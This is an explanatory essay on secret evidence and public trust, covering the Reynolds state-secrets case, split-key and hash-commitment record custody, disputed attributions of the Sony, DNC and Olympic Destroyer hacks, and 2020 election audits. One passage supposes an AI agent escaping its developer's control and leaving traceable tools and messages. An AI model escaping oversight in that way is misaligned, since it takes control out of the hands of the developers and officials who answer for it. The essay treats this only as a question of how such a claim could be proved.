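On 6 October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia. Nine of the 13 people aboard died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

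The Air Force refused to release the documents. Its secretary, Thomas Finletter, told the court that the aircraft had been on "a highly secret mission". Its chief lawyer swore that releasing them would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. The trial judge asked to read the documents in private so he could decide for himself. When the government refused, he treated its negligence as established and awarded the widows $225,000. An appeals court agreed with him.

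The Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three. Under *United States v. Reynolds*, the department head must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret. The more the other side needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim, but if the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the privilege holds however great the need. The majority upheld the Air Force's claim although no judge had read the report. It noted that the Air Force had offered to let the widows question the surviving crew instead. The widows settled for $170,000.

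In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, a daughter of one of the engineers, found a website selling old military accident reports and bought the one on her father's crash, which the Air Force had declassified by then. The government had withheld the report on grounds of national security, but it contained no details of how the secret equipment worked. It attributed the crash to an engine fire and found that the Air Force had not installed heat shields that its own technical orders required. The investigators had not considered the aircraft safe to fly without them. These findings were strong evidence for the widows' claim of negligence.

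The families went back to court and accused the government of deceiving the judges. In 2005 a federal appeals court rejected the accusation. It reasoned that the Air Force might have meant that the report as a whole, including its details about the B-29, could help an enemy. That is possible, since the B-29 was an important American bomber at the time of the claim and the Cold War had begun, but officials may also have wanted to avoid blame. Either way, the widows lost their evidence, and the trial judge could have tested the claim in an afternoon if he had been allowed to read the report.

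The government could claim the state secrets privilege in a lawsuit over an AI incident even if it was not a party. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan*, former prisoners sued a Boeing subsidiary that had allegedly helped plan CIA flights to places where they were tortured. The government intervened to claim the privilege, and in 2010 an appeals court dismissed the case by six votes to five. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, the government could try to intervene in the same way. Since 2009 the Justice Department's policy has been not to defend the privilege when its purpose is to conceal lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but the department itself judges whether it is following that policy.

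Courts have been much less willing to stop publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War that a former official had leaked. A victim that has its own server logs can give them to a newspaper even if a court will not admit them as evidence, unless it has agreed to keep them secret. The widows in *Reynolds* had no such records because the Air Force held all the information about the crash.

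### Copies abroad, split keys and early commitments

A developer that fears a raid, or a critic who fears a cover-up, might want the records kept out of any one government's reach. The simplest precaution is to deposit a copy in another country with someone the developer does not control. If the developer can recall or delete the copy, an American court can order it to do so. The contract should therefore bar the developer from doing either for a fixed period, perhaps five years.

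A 2019 agreement between the United States and Britain lets investigators in each country send certain demands for data directly to providers in the other, so a copy of the records held by a British cloud company is less independent than it looks. A foreign custodian may also leak the records, or its government may seize them for the hacking techniques they contain. Export rules might prevent the developer from sending some of that material abroad.

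Encryption with a split key reduces the risk from any single custodian. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. For a key that any two of three people can recover, the developer turns the key into a number, say 7, and draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at that height:

```
y = 7 + 4x

share 1:  x = 1, y = 11
share 2:  x = 2, y = 15
share 3:  x = 3, y = 19
```

Two points determine a line, so the holders of shares 1 and 3 can recover the key together. Their points, (1, 11) and (3, 19), give a slope of 4, so the line crosses the y-axis at 11 − 4 = 7, which is the key. The holder of share 1 alone can't find the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Real systems choose the slope at random and use a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key. To require three holders, the developer uses a curve that takes three points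 to determine.

If the decryption key is split among five holders and any three can open the file, a government with power over two holders can neither open the file nor stop the other three from opening it. A government with power over three can do both. The five shares should therefore be spread across at least three countries, with no more than two under any one government's control. Each country should also have a copy of the encrypted file, because the key is useless if police seize the only copy.

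Splitting the key protects only the deposited copy. The developer usually needs a readable version for its own work, and a government with a warrant can take that version without needing the key. The deposit is useful afterwards, when the developer no longer has its records or somebody doubts the version the government released.

| Defence | Seizure | Secrecy | Deletion | Selective release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
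| Independent copies in several countries | Other copies survive a raid in one country | A foreign holder can publish, unless its own government or contract prevents it | One surviving copy is enough | A holder can supply what the first release left out |
| Key split among five holders, three required | No government with fewer than three shares can read the deposited copy | Any three willing holders can open it | Two shares can be lost, but some copy of the file must survive | Three holders can open the whole record |
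| Commitment published early | Exposes later changes to the seized record | Shows that a record exists but not what it contains | Shows that a logged record is missing but cannot restore it | Shows how many entries are missing, if the log's size is public |

Selective release is particularly dangerous because every published word may be genuine. A government that had seized OpenAI's 1,300 transcripts could publish the ten most alarming messages, or a developer could publish ten harmless ones. If outsiders already held a witnessed root for the full log, critics could ask for the missing entries by number, but nothing would force anyone to hand them over.

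A developer would do better to combine these measures by committing to its log as it writes it, sending encrypted copies to custodians in several countries, and splitting the key among several holders. The contract would set out when the holders may open the records. It could reasonably require a public claim that an incident occurred, followed by a request from a court or an agreed investigator, and leave the holders free to disclose their decision. Each week's records should have a separate key so that the holders can open one week without opening the rest. Holders could still refuse out of fear or misjudge which request is legitimate, and developers would have to trust them with material that might embarrass or endanger many people. No major AI developer is publicly known to use such an arrangement for its incident records.

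The early commitment is the easiest part to carry out, but it doesn't give anyone access to the record. If the Air Force had published a hash of its accident report in 1948, Loether could have confirmed half a century later that the copy she bought was unaltered. But her mother, one of the widows who sued, still couldn't have used the hash to read the report during the case.

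## Disputed attribution of cyberattacks based on secret evidence

Governments have announced who was responsible for several large cyberattacks while keeping their evidence secret, and enough has come out since to compare the announcements with later evidence. Political scientist Florian Egloff's *Public Attribution of Cyber Intrusions* (2020) divides attribution into "sense-making", in which officials determine who carried out an attack, and "meaning-making", in which they decide what to tell the public. Classified evidence can be strong enough to convince officials and still be useless for persuading anyone else.

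### Sony Pictures, 2014

On 24 November 2014 a cyberattack on the film studio Sony Pictures became public. The attackers, who called themselves the Guardians of Peace, had stolen emails and unreleased films and disabled thousands of computers. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about the assassination of North Korea's leader.

The FBI blamed the North Korean government on 19 December in a short statement, *SONY Investigation, Federal Bureau of Investigation Update* (2014), which gave three technical reasons. The malware that wiped Sony's computers resembled earlier malware that the FBI attributed to North Korea. The Sony malware also contained internet addresses that had communicated with known North Korean infrastructure. The tools used against Sony resembled those used in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and media. All three reasons depended on earlier attributions,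 and the FBI did not publish the evidence for those either. Krebs (2014), a journalist who covers computer crime, reported that the FBI said it had based its conclusion only "in part" on these points and could not disclose all its sources.

Many security researchers were unconvinced. Rob Graham of Errata Security told The Christian Science Monitor (*Security experts*) that the statement mostly repeated public information. Schneier, in *Did North Korea Really Attack Sony?*, called such evidence easy to fake and misread. He noted that the attackers made explicit threats about the film only after the press suggested a connection. *Security Community Debates Source of Sony Pictures Hack* (Lemos, 2014) reports that the security company Norse suspected an insider and briefed the FBI on its theory on 29 December.

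James Comey, the FBI's director, responded on 7 January 2015 with newly declassified details. According to Just Security's *Text of FBI Director’s Remarks*, he said that the attackers had usually hidden behind other computers, but had several times mistakenly connected directly from addresses that only North Korea used. He added that a team from across the intelligence agencies had looked for other explanations and reached the same conclusion. This claim was more specific than those made in December, but the FBI did not publish the addresses, so outsiders could not check who used them.

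In the New York Times article *N.S.A. Breached North Korean Networks Before Sony Attack, Officials Say*, Sanger and Fackler (2015) then cited unnamed officials and experts who said that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been breaking into North Korean networks since 2010, and that the evidence it gathered there had been critical in persuading President Obama that North Korea was responsible. Dawn reported that US intelligence officials would not confirm the story. The story also raised the question of why the NSA had not warned Sony. According to the Times, as relayed in CIO's *Inside North Korea's network, NSA saw signs of Sony attack*, the agency saw signs of the attack but understood their extent only in retrospect.

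This story changed Schneier's mind, as he wrote two years later in *Attributing the DNC Hacks to Russia*, although nobody had shown him any of the secret evidence. Others remained doubtful. Tal Klein of the security company Adallom told eWeek's *Doubts Persist Over North Korean Link to Sony Hack Despite NSA Claim* that there might be evidence "that I will never be able to see", but the attack still looked like revenge. A Columbia University blog post, *Did the DPRK Hack Sony?* (2014), had already argued that similar stories in December were official statements without a name attached. If so, the FBI and the leaks were not independent sources, because both came from the government.

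Evidence that outsiders could examine came later, in February 2016, when the security company Novetta and several partners published *Operation Blockbuster*, an analysis of the Sony malware and related programs. They concluded that the attack was not the work of insiders or activists. They could not identify a government from the code alone, but thought their findings could support the FBI's claim.

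In September 2018 the Justice Department unsealed charges against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. The complaint runs to 179 pages, according to Courthouse News. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Shields (2018) describes using about 100 search warrants to examine roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts. An account in Park's own name, which he had used while working for Chosun Expo, allegedly a front company for the North Korean government, had several connections to one under the alias "Kim Hyon Woo". The alias account was linked, through account registrations or a shared computer, to at least three others that the hackers had used against targets including Sony and the central bank of Bangladesh.

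These were counterparty records, held by email and social media companies that could have contradicted Shields if he had misdescribed them. The Justice Department's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* adds that prosecutors gave security companies details of the accounts so they could investigate independently. However, a complaint has to establish only probable cause, and Park has not stood trial. The complaint is strong public support for the FBI's conclusion, but it came nearly four years after the US government asked people to accept that conclusion.

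### The Democratic National Committee, 2016

On 14 June 2016 the security company CrowdStrike announced that two groups linked to Russian intelligence had broken into the network of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the US Democratic Party's governing body. One had been in the network since the summer of 2015 and the other since April 2016. CrowdStrike (2020) reproduces the original announcement, which included five file hashes and seven server addresses. Critics of Anthropic's espionage report objected that it lacked indicators of this kind.

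Two other companies, Fidelis and FireEye, supported CrowdStrike's analysis. In July Thomas Rid, who studies intelligence and cyber conflict, pointed out that malware from the DNC contained a server address also found in malware from a 2015 break-in at the German parliament. The evidence about the hack of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, was more direct because WikiLeaks published his emails, including the fake Google warning that had tricked him. emptywheel's *The Evidence to Prove the Russian Hack* ranked that message as probably the best public evidence.

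None of this was conclusive, as the companies admitted to Time (*Here's The Evidence Russia Hacked The Democratic National Committee*). The Intercept (2016) pointed to the companies' repeated use of words such as "possibly" and "appears", and asked whether the United States should base policy towards a nuclear power on suggestions, however strong.

The government's own publications did not help much. On 29 December the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security released a long list of technical indicators, many of them addresses that large numbers of innocent people also used. The next day the Washington Post wrongly reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electricity grid through a company in Vermont. One laptop that was not connected to the grid had contacted an address on the list, apparently when an employee checked his Yahoo email. The newspaper corrected the story, but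 officials had already condemned Russia for the supposed attack.

On 6 January 2017 the intelligence agencies published a declassified assessment that President Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the election. They acknowledged that it did not include the full supporting evidence. Techdirt complained in *What The US Intelligence 'Russia Hacked Our Election' Report Could Have Said* that the assessment also left out good evidence that was already public.

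#### The servers and the disk images

Critics, including President Trump, asked why the FBI had never taken the DNC's servers. Comey testified that the FBI had asked for access, but the DNC said the FBI had not. CrowdStrike copied every byte of the machines' drives and memory, a standard process called imaging, and says it gave the FBI all the forensic evidence the bureau requested. An image can be better evidence than the machine because it preserves the contents of memory, which are wiped when a computer restarts.

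The critics still had a point about who controlled the evidence. The DNC was paying CrowdStrike, and prosecutors disclosed in 2019 that they had received the company's reports as redacted drafts. The DNC's lawyers assured them that the redactions covered only repairs and future security. CrowdStrike could have answered any suspicion of later editing by giving an outside party hashes of the images on the day it made them.

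In May 2020 Congress released testimony in which Shawn Henry, a CrowdStrike executive, said the company "did not have concrete evidence" that data had left the DNC. CrowdStrike had no sensor recording the network traffic at the time, so it had inferred the theft from other traces. Henry also repeated that CrowdStrike had high confidence that the Russian government had broken in. That is a separate question from what the intruders took, but some commentators treated his statement about the data as a retraction of the whole finding.

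#### The file-copy-speed argument

In July 2017 a group of former US intelligence officers argued that an insider had leaked the data. They relied on an anonymous analyst who had studied the timestamps on files released by "Guccifer 2.0", an online persona that claimed to have hacked the DNC alone. The timestamps suggested that somebody had copied 1,976 megabytes in 87 seconds on 5 July 2016:

```
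1,976 / 87 = 22.7 megabytes per second, or about 182 megabits per second
```

The former officers considered 182 megabits per second too fast for a transfer over the internet, but normal for a USB drive. Their arithmetic was correct, but the timestamps recorded only the last time somebody copied the files. A hacker who stole them in May could have copied them between two of his own machines in July. Data centres also commonly have faster connections than that, and anyone can set a computer's clock to a false time. The files were also not the DNC emails that WikiLeaks published.

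Several members of the group publicly disagreed with its conclusion. In 2018 William Binney, a former NSA technical director who had promoted the argument, told the journalist Duncan Campbell that there was no evidence to prove where the copying took place. A transfer speed can rule out a theft only if investigators know which connection the thief used, and the same is true of stolen model weights.

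#### The indictment and the Senate's review

On 13 July 2018 the special counsel, Robert Mueller, charged 12 officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. He named the officers, their units and the units' addresses. According to the indictment, officers logged into a GRU server on 15 June 2016 and, between 4:19 and 4:56 pm Moscow time, searched for several English phrases, including "worldwide known" and "think twice about". At 7:02 pm Guccifer 2.0 published its first post, which contained both phrases.

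The prosecutors didn't explain how they knew about searches made through a server in Moscow, so part of the basis for their accusations remained secret. But they had made claims that other evidence could contradict. In October the Dutch government named four GRU officers whom it had caught near the headquarters of the world's chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, found that one of them had a car registered at 20 Komsomolsky Prospekt in Moscow, the address Mueller had given for GRU Unit 26165. The match supports his description of the unit but doesn't prove that the unit hacked the DNC.

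The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed the January 2017 assessment with access to classified material. In April 2020 its Republican chairman, Richard Burr, said it had found "no reason to dispute" the agencies' conclusions. That finding carries weight because many of his party's voters would have preferred the opposite. But the committee blacked out much of its report, so the public had to trust the senators as well as the agencies.

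#### The documents declassified in 2025

In July 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, declassified documents that she said showed Obama's officials had "manufactured" intelligence. Several of the documents recorded judgments from 2016 that Russia was not likely to change the vote count, or had not done so. Obama's office and other Democrats replied that the January 2017 assessment had never claimed that Russia changed votes. They are right on that point, because stealing a party's emails is a different operation from altering vote totals.

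Gabbard had better support in a September 2016 assessment, which recorded that the FBI and NSA had low confidence in attributing the leaks to Russia. Her critics could answer that the agencies learned more over the next four months, and that identifying who published stolen files is harder than identifying who broke in. A CIA review released that same July criticised the January assessment for its rushed preparation and its "high confidence" that Putin had aspired to help Trump win. The NSA had only moderate confidence in that judgment from the start.

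These documents are a good reason to be less certain about Putin's motives and how officials handled the assessment. They do not identify anyone else who might have broken into the DNC, and they do not change the evidence from the malware, the Podesta email and the 2018 charges.

### Olympic Destroyer, 2018

On 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a cyberattack disrupted the organisers' website, the stadium's Wi-Fi and other systems. Technicians restored them by the next morning. Researchers at Cisco called the malware Olympic Destroyer, and companies that examined it found clues pointing to North Korea and, in some cases, China.

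Two weeks later the Washington Post reported that, according to unnamed US officials, Russia had carried out the attack and tried to make North Korea look responsible. Schneier noted in *Entries Tagged "attribution"* that the evidence was classified, so outsiders could not verify the claim.

The most convincing clue against North Korea was in the "Rich header", a little-known block of data that Microsoft's programming tools add to a program. It records which tools and versions were used to build the program. The header in Olympic Destroyer's data-wiping component exactly matched one from a program by the Lazarus Group, the hackers the US government blamed for the Sony attack.

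Igor Soumenkov of the security company Kaspersky checked whether the header also matched the program it was in, a test that anyone with a sample could repeat. In *The Devil's in the Rich Header* (March 2018), he explained that the header recorded tools from the 1990s, but the code referred to a software library that those tools did not use. The code had been built with Microsoft's 2010 tools, so somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program.

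Soumenkov had shown that the evidence was forged, but not who forged it. The journalist Andy Greenberg's book *Sandworm* (2019) describes how Michael Matonis, a researcher at FireEye, started from infected documents related to the attack and traced their servers to a web domain that hackers had used against US state election boards in 2016. US officials attributed that campaign to the GRU. The anonymous officials of February 2018 had apparently been right, since in October 2020 US prosecutors charged six GRU officers over Olympic Destroyer and other attacks, and Britain blamed the GRU the same day.

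The forgers had faked a resemblance to earlier North Korean code, the kind of evidence that the FBI listed first in its Sony statement. By 2018 researchers had published a great deal about Lazarus's programs, which helped outsiders check the Sony attribution but also gave forgers something to copy.

### What persuaded informed doubters

Schneier observed in *Attack Attribution and Cyber Conflict* (2015) that a government needs different evidence to convince itself, its adversary and the public. Official confidence alone did little to convince the public in these cases. Many researchers still doubted the Sony attribution after Comey said he had "very high confidence" in it. Krebs (2017) cited Sony as an example of how hard it is to win support for an attribution even when people already despise the accused government.

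Evidence that other people could test, such as a file hash, a malware sample or an address in Moscow, was more useful. Agreement between companies and allies also helped, provided they had their own evidence. Security companies profit from dramatic findings, but each also has a motive to expose a rival's mistake. An ally that only repeats American intelligence adds almost no evidence. In 2018 Dutch journalists reported that their country's intelligence service had broken into the network of one of the Russian groups and had warned the United States about the hacking of the DNC. If true, this was independent evidence, although it was also secret.

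Detailed charges were useful evidence because a false name, time or address might have embarrassed the prosecutors. They did not convince everyone, and some people would have rejected any evidence. Schneier's change of mind over Sony is an exception, because a newspaper's account of how the government could know who was responsible was enough to persuade him. It was reasonable for him to become more confident in the attribution, but an invented account could have persuaded him too.

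Later evidence supported the government in all three cases, but famous cases are a poor sample of such accusations. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, officials suspected Iraq of breaking into US military computers. The intruders turned out to be two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli. The secret evidence about Iraq's weapons in 2003 was also wrong, and the consequences were far worse.

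Governments also have good reasons for secrecy. The law professor Jack Goldsmith, quoted in Just Security, warned that attackers who learn how investigators identified them can hide better next time. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), accept that risk but argue that governments should often publish more, because details make a claim more credible and let outsiders correct or add to it. Kristen Eichensehr, in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020), goes further and argues that international law should require states to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check an accusation.

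A government that claims to have secret evidence of an escaped AI could meet Eichensehr's standard without revealing its sources. It could name the model, the hours and the systems affected, and publish hashes and addresses for possible victims to check. It could also get records from the developer's cloud provider by court order, as Shields did with email companies, and cite those instead of intelligence. Investigators would still have to consider whether the clues were planted, because a human hacker could copy an agent's tools and messages as easily as Olympic Destroyer's developers copied a header. If officials offer only their confidence, the claim should be treated roughly as the FBI's statement should have been on 19 December 2014, as grounds for temporary precautions but not for a permanent law or retaliation against another country.

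### Proposals for an independent attribution body

Several groups have proposed that someone other than the accusing government should publicly attribute cyberattacks. In 2016 Microsoft suggested an international body of technical experts, partly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. RAND's *Stateless Attribution* (2017), which Microsoft funded, proposed a "Global Cyber Attribution Consortium" of researchers from companies and universities, with no formal role for governments. The consortium would investigate major attacks and publish its evidence, methods and level of confidence for others to review.

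Such a body could have tested the copy-speed argument or the Rich header as well as any government. It would have had much more trouble with the NSA's evidence about Sony, because no agency would willingly show foreign experts its secret access. It would also depend on victims for disk images and logs, and a company that feared lawsuits might refuse. Excluding governments protects the body's independence but leaves out the organisations with the most evidence and the power to compel more.

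A finding from an independent body would not end the dispute either. In 2018 the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons gave it the power to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. When its investigators blamed the Syrian air force in 2020, Syria and Russia rejected the finding. But the investigation gave other governments a published account of the evidence that did not come from the United States government.

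A body inside one government is easier to set up than an international one, but also easier to remove. The United States created a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major incidents. Its members came from government and industry, and it had no power to issue subpoenas. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed them while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. Egloff, in *Contested Public Attributions of Cyber Incidents and the Role of Academia* (2020), puts more hope in university researchers who examine official claims in public. They can start without a treaty, and no single government can dismiss them all, but they can assess only the evidence others give them.

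## Why audits and recounts did not end the 2020 fraud claims

In the cyberattack cases, most doubters never saw the government's best evidence. The evidence about the 2020 US presidential election was mostly on paper, and election workers recounted much of it while party observers watched. Joe Biden had narrowly beaten President Donald Trump in several states, and Trump said he had lost the election because of fraud. No recount, audit or court case changed the winner in any state, but in 2023 about three in ten Americans told pollsters that Biden had won only through fraud.

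### Paper ballots and risk-limiting audits

Georgia counted its presidential votes three times. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Pitts v. United States* (2026), a ruling on the later seizure of ballots from the state's largest county, describes how voting worked there. Absentee voters filled in a paper ballot at home. In-person voters used a touchscreen machine, which printed a ballot with their choices in a QR code. A scanner recorded the votes on each ballot and saved an image of it. After the polls closed, workers printed a paper tape of each scanner's totals. The images and tapes help with cross-checking, but the paper ballots determine the winner.

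Each printed ballot also listed the voter's choices in words, which people read in a hand count. A hand count can therefore reveal that a scanner misread the code, but not that a touchscreen printed the wrong name without the voter noticing.

A risk-limiting audit checks a machine count against a random sample of paper ballots. Auditors keep drawing ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, or have counted every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit would approve a wrong winner. According to the Carter Center, which observed Georgia's audit, state law set the limit at 10%.

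One standard method, known as BRAVO, keeps a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the reported winner has 55% of the vote in a two-person race. The auditors multiply the score by 1.10 for each sampled ballot that favours the winner and by 0.90 for each that favours the loser, and they stop when it reaches 10. If the race was really a tie, the two multipliers average out at 1, so the score has no tendency to grow and has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 10. If the reported result is correct, the average number of ballots needed is roughly:

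```
ballots ≈ 2 × ln(1 / risk limit) / margin²  =  4.6 / margin²   (for a 10% limit)
```

| Winner's share | Margin | Ballots needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 460 |
| 50.5% | 1% | 46,000 |
| 50.12% (about the result in Georgia) | 0.24% | 800,000 |

Halving the margin of victory quadruples the number of ballots an audit must sample. In 2020, finding the 800,000 ballots sampled in Georgia, stored in boxes across 159 counties, could have taken longer than counting all 5 million, so the secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, ordered a full hand tally. Trump won Georgia by about two percentage points in 2024, and auditors needed to count only 442 batches of ballots by hand, according to Georgia CEO's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024).

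### The counts and the court cases

Georgia's 2020 hand tally found real mistakes. Four counties had left more than 5,000 ballots out of their first counts, and adding them cut Biden's lead by over 1,000 votes. After that correction, the hand tally gave Biden a lead of 12,284, which was 496 votes fewer than in the machine count. VotingWorks (2020), the nonprofit that supplied the audit software, reported that the total number of votes differed by 0.1053% between the two counts. Earlier research had found differences of 1 to 1.5% from ordinary human error. VotingWorks also cautioned that such an audit confirms the winner, not the exact margin.

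Trump then asked for a machine recount, which left Biden ahead by 11,779 votes. In January 2021 Trump told Raffensperger by phone that he wanted "to find 11,780 votes", as Boniello recalls in *Judge Backtracks After Ordering Release of Disputed 2020 Ballots*.

In Wisconsin, Trump's campaign paid $3 million for a recount of the two most Democratic large counties, Milwaukee and Dane. Republicans in Arizona's Senate hired Cyber Ninjas, a security company, to audit the vote in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. The company had never audited an election, and its chief executive had promoted fraud claims online.

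| Check | Votes covered | Who ran it | Change in Biden's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia hand tally, November 2020 | 5 million | County officials under a Republican secretary of state | −496 |
| Georgia machine recount, December 2020 | 5 million | The same officials | −891 from the first certified result |
| Wisconsin recount, November 2020 | 800,000 | County officials, at the Trump campaign's expense | +87 |
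| Maricopa County review, 2021 | 2.1 million | Cyber Ninjas, for Arizona's Senate | +360 |

Trump still said the Arizona review had uncovered fraud. Its report raised other suspicions, including that 23,344 postal votes might have come from people who had moved house. In January 2022 Maricopa County, whose governing board had a Republican majority, replied that it had found fewer than 100 questionable ballots. The county replaced voting machines it had handed over for the review, because nobody could be sure what the contractors had done to them.

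*Lost, Not Stolen* (2022), a report by eight prominent conservatives, examined 64 court cases that Trump and his supporters brought. Judges dismissed 20 before a hearing on the merits, and the plaintiffs dropped another 14. Trump's side won only one of the remaining 30, a Pennsylvania case that involved too few votes to change the result. His supporters had 30 hearings in which to present evidence, though they could fairly say that courts never examined the evidence in many of the cases. Judge Stephanos Bibas, whom Trump had appointed, wrote in one appeal: "Charges require specific allegations and then proof. We have neither here."

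A recount cannot detect votes by ineligible people, because nobody can trace a secret ballot to the voter. Investigators have to check voter lists and signatures instead. In December 2020 Georgia officials examined 15,118 signed ballot envelopes and found no fraudulent ballots, but the envelopes came from Cobb County, which was not the county that Trump's supporters suspected most.

### Custody problems in Fulton County

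Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta and is heavily Democratic, gave the claimants better material than anywhere else because it had kept poor records. Seven Hills Strategies, the independent monitor the state hired, called the processing of absentee ballots "extremely sloppy". It saw unattended ballots, unsealed bags, and auditors who did not write down seal numbers, but no sign of dishonesty.

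These lapses matter because a count is reliable only if the ballots were kept safe beforehand. If an intruder had swapped ballots before the first count, all three counts would have produced the same wrong result, much as a log can preserve a false entry. In 2026 an FBI agent's affidavit collected the main claims about Fulton, and the court's ruling presents them alongside responses from officials and an expert witness for the county.

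| Claim | Answer | What remains unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 18,000 ballot images from the recount are missing | Officials count ballots, not images, and a memory card may have failed | Nobody can use those images to recheck the recount |
| Tapes covering about 315,000 ballots lack the required signatures | The recount scanned the ballots again and did not need the tapes | The county lost one check on its first count |
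| Some tapes came from a different scanner than the one that read the ballots | Staff moved memory cards from early-voting scanners so they could print the results on election night | The answer relies on secure storage of the cards |
| The county scanned some ballots twice | The county blamed human error, and the duplicates seemed to favour Trump | The recount total is slightly wrong |
| In one box, 107 absentee ballots had no folds and identical votes | Staff copy damaged ballots onto clean paper, and overseas ballots can also lack folds | These practices do not explain identical votes |

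*Federal authorities interview ex-Fulton elections director Richard Barron* (Groves, 2026) reports that 17,852 ballot images are missing and that workers probably scanned over 3,000 ballots twice. State investigators told a court in 2021 that they had searched the boxes said to contain unfolded ballots and found no counterfeits.

The affidavit also cites missing files of SHA hashes, the same kind of hash that tamper-evident logs use. One witness called their absence a "red flag" for manipulation of the ballot images. Missing hashes make it harder to rule out tampering, but they do not show that anyone altered the images, and the county could still check the paper ballots.

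Fulton's first count and its recount differed by 852 ballots out of more than 527,000, far fewer than Biden's statewide lead of 11,779. The affidavit reported an earlier recount figure that was 17,434 ballots short, and the judge thought this passage misleading. A state election official conceded to the FBI that matching totals would not reveal a one-for-one swap of false ballots for real ones. Each swap of a Trump ballot for a Biden ballot would change the margin by two, so about 5,890 undetected swaps would account for Biden's lead. The official thought that large-scale tampering in crowded counting rooms was "barely possible", and investigators have produced no evidence of it.

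### Polls on belief in fraud

Polls show little sign that the checks changed minds. Monmouth University repeatedly asked whether Biden had won "fair and square" or "due to voter fraud". In November 2020, 32% of Americans chose fraud. The figure was still 32% in June 2021 and 30% in June 2023, after the Arizona review and nearly all the lawsuits had ended.

Republicans' acceptance of the result fell. In December 2021, 39% of Republicans told a Washington Post and University of Maryland poll that Biden's election was legitimate, but only 31% said so two years later. In CNN's polling, the share of Republicans and people who leaned Republican who said Biden had not "legitimately" won enough votes to become president rose from 63% earlier in 2023 to 69% in July. The polls asked different questions, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

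Arceneaux and Truex (2023) tracked opinion during the dispute and report in *Donald Trump and the Lie* that belief in the fraud claims did not change appreciably after important political events in the months around the election.

Trump's voters regained confidence in election administration when he won. In Pew Research Center surveys, 21% of them said that officials had run the 2020 election well, and 93% said so about 2024. Among voters for the Democratic candidates, the share fell from 94% to 84%. Election procedures had not improved enough in four years to explain the 72-point rise among Trump's voters.

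### Experiments with audits and corrections

In experiments, people respond to information about audits, but who conducted the audit can matter more to them than what it found. *Trust in the Count* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, 2024) described hypothetical audits to 2,000 Americans. Features such as who conducted the audit and how officials announced the result affected confidence more than the size of the error it found. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly. Georgia's small discrepancy of 0.1053% may therefore have impressed statisticians more than voters.

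Ordinary fact-checks seem to do less. After the 2018 midterm elections, Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues (2021) studied more than 4,000 Americans and showed some of them politicians' unsupported claims of voter fraud. *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* reports that the claims lowered confidence, mainly among Republicans and people who approved of Trump. Adding corrections from mainstream sources did not measurably restore it.

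Corrections from a person's own party work better. Clayton and Willer (2023) found that Republican voters gained confidence in elections after seeing Republican politicians vouch for the 2020 result, and that Democratic politicians were less persuasive. In experiments in the United States and Brazil, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) tested messages from politicians who had spoken against their own side's interest, and advance explanations of how officials protect elections. Both increased confidence. But participants in an experiment hear one message and answer questions soon afterwards, whereas a Republican who heard Raffensperger defend the count would also have heard Trump attack him, probably many times.

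### Why people went on believing

Partisan loyalty explains much of why the fraud claims persisted. While officials were still counting votes in November 2020, Botvinik-Nezer, Jones and Wager (2023) showed 1,642 Americans hypothetical results. People on both sides became more suspicious of fraud when their candidate lost and less suspicious when he won. Their model in *A belief systems analysis of fraud beliefs following the 2020 US election* uses Bayes' rule to show how this can happen without faulty logic. Someone who is sure that Trump was ahead, and that any cheating would help Biden, will treat a Biden win as evidence of cheating. A recount only confirms the result that this person already attributes to cheating.

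Many more losing voters alleged fraud in 2020 than in 2024, when Harris conceded the next day. Loyalty alone cannot explain that difference, and cues from leaders probably account for much of it. Trump was still giving such cues on 16 July 2026, when he told the country in a televised address that its elections were "rigged and stolen", as KCUR's *Why did Kansas City FBI get involved after Hunter Biden laptop case?* (2026) reports. Other politicians had reason to follow him. Arceneaux and Truex found that Republican voters rewarded hypothetical candidates who repeated the claim.

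People may also distrust whoever holds the records. Many Republicans had little reason to trust Democratic officials in Atlanta, and the findings on who conducts an audit support this explanation. Arizona should have been a good test of this, because examiners chosen by Trump's side counted the ballots and found more votes for Biden. National belief in fraud barely changed, but Trump told his supporters that the review had proved him right, so many of them may never have learned what the count found.

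Some respondents might have endorsed the claim without believing it, to show support for Trump. Graham and Yair (2023) tested this in *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* with several techniques, including list experiments, in which people report how many statements they agree with but not which ones. They found little sign of insincere answers. This finding is consistent with the importance of leaders' cues, because people can sincerely hold a belief they haven't thought much about.

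### The FBI takes the ballots

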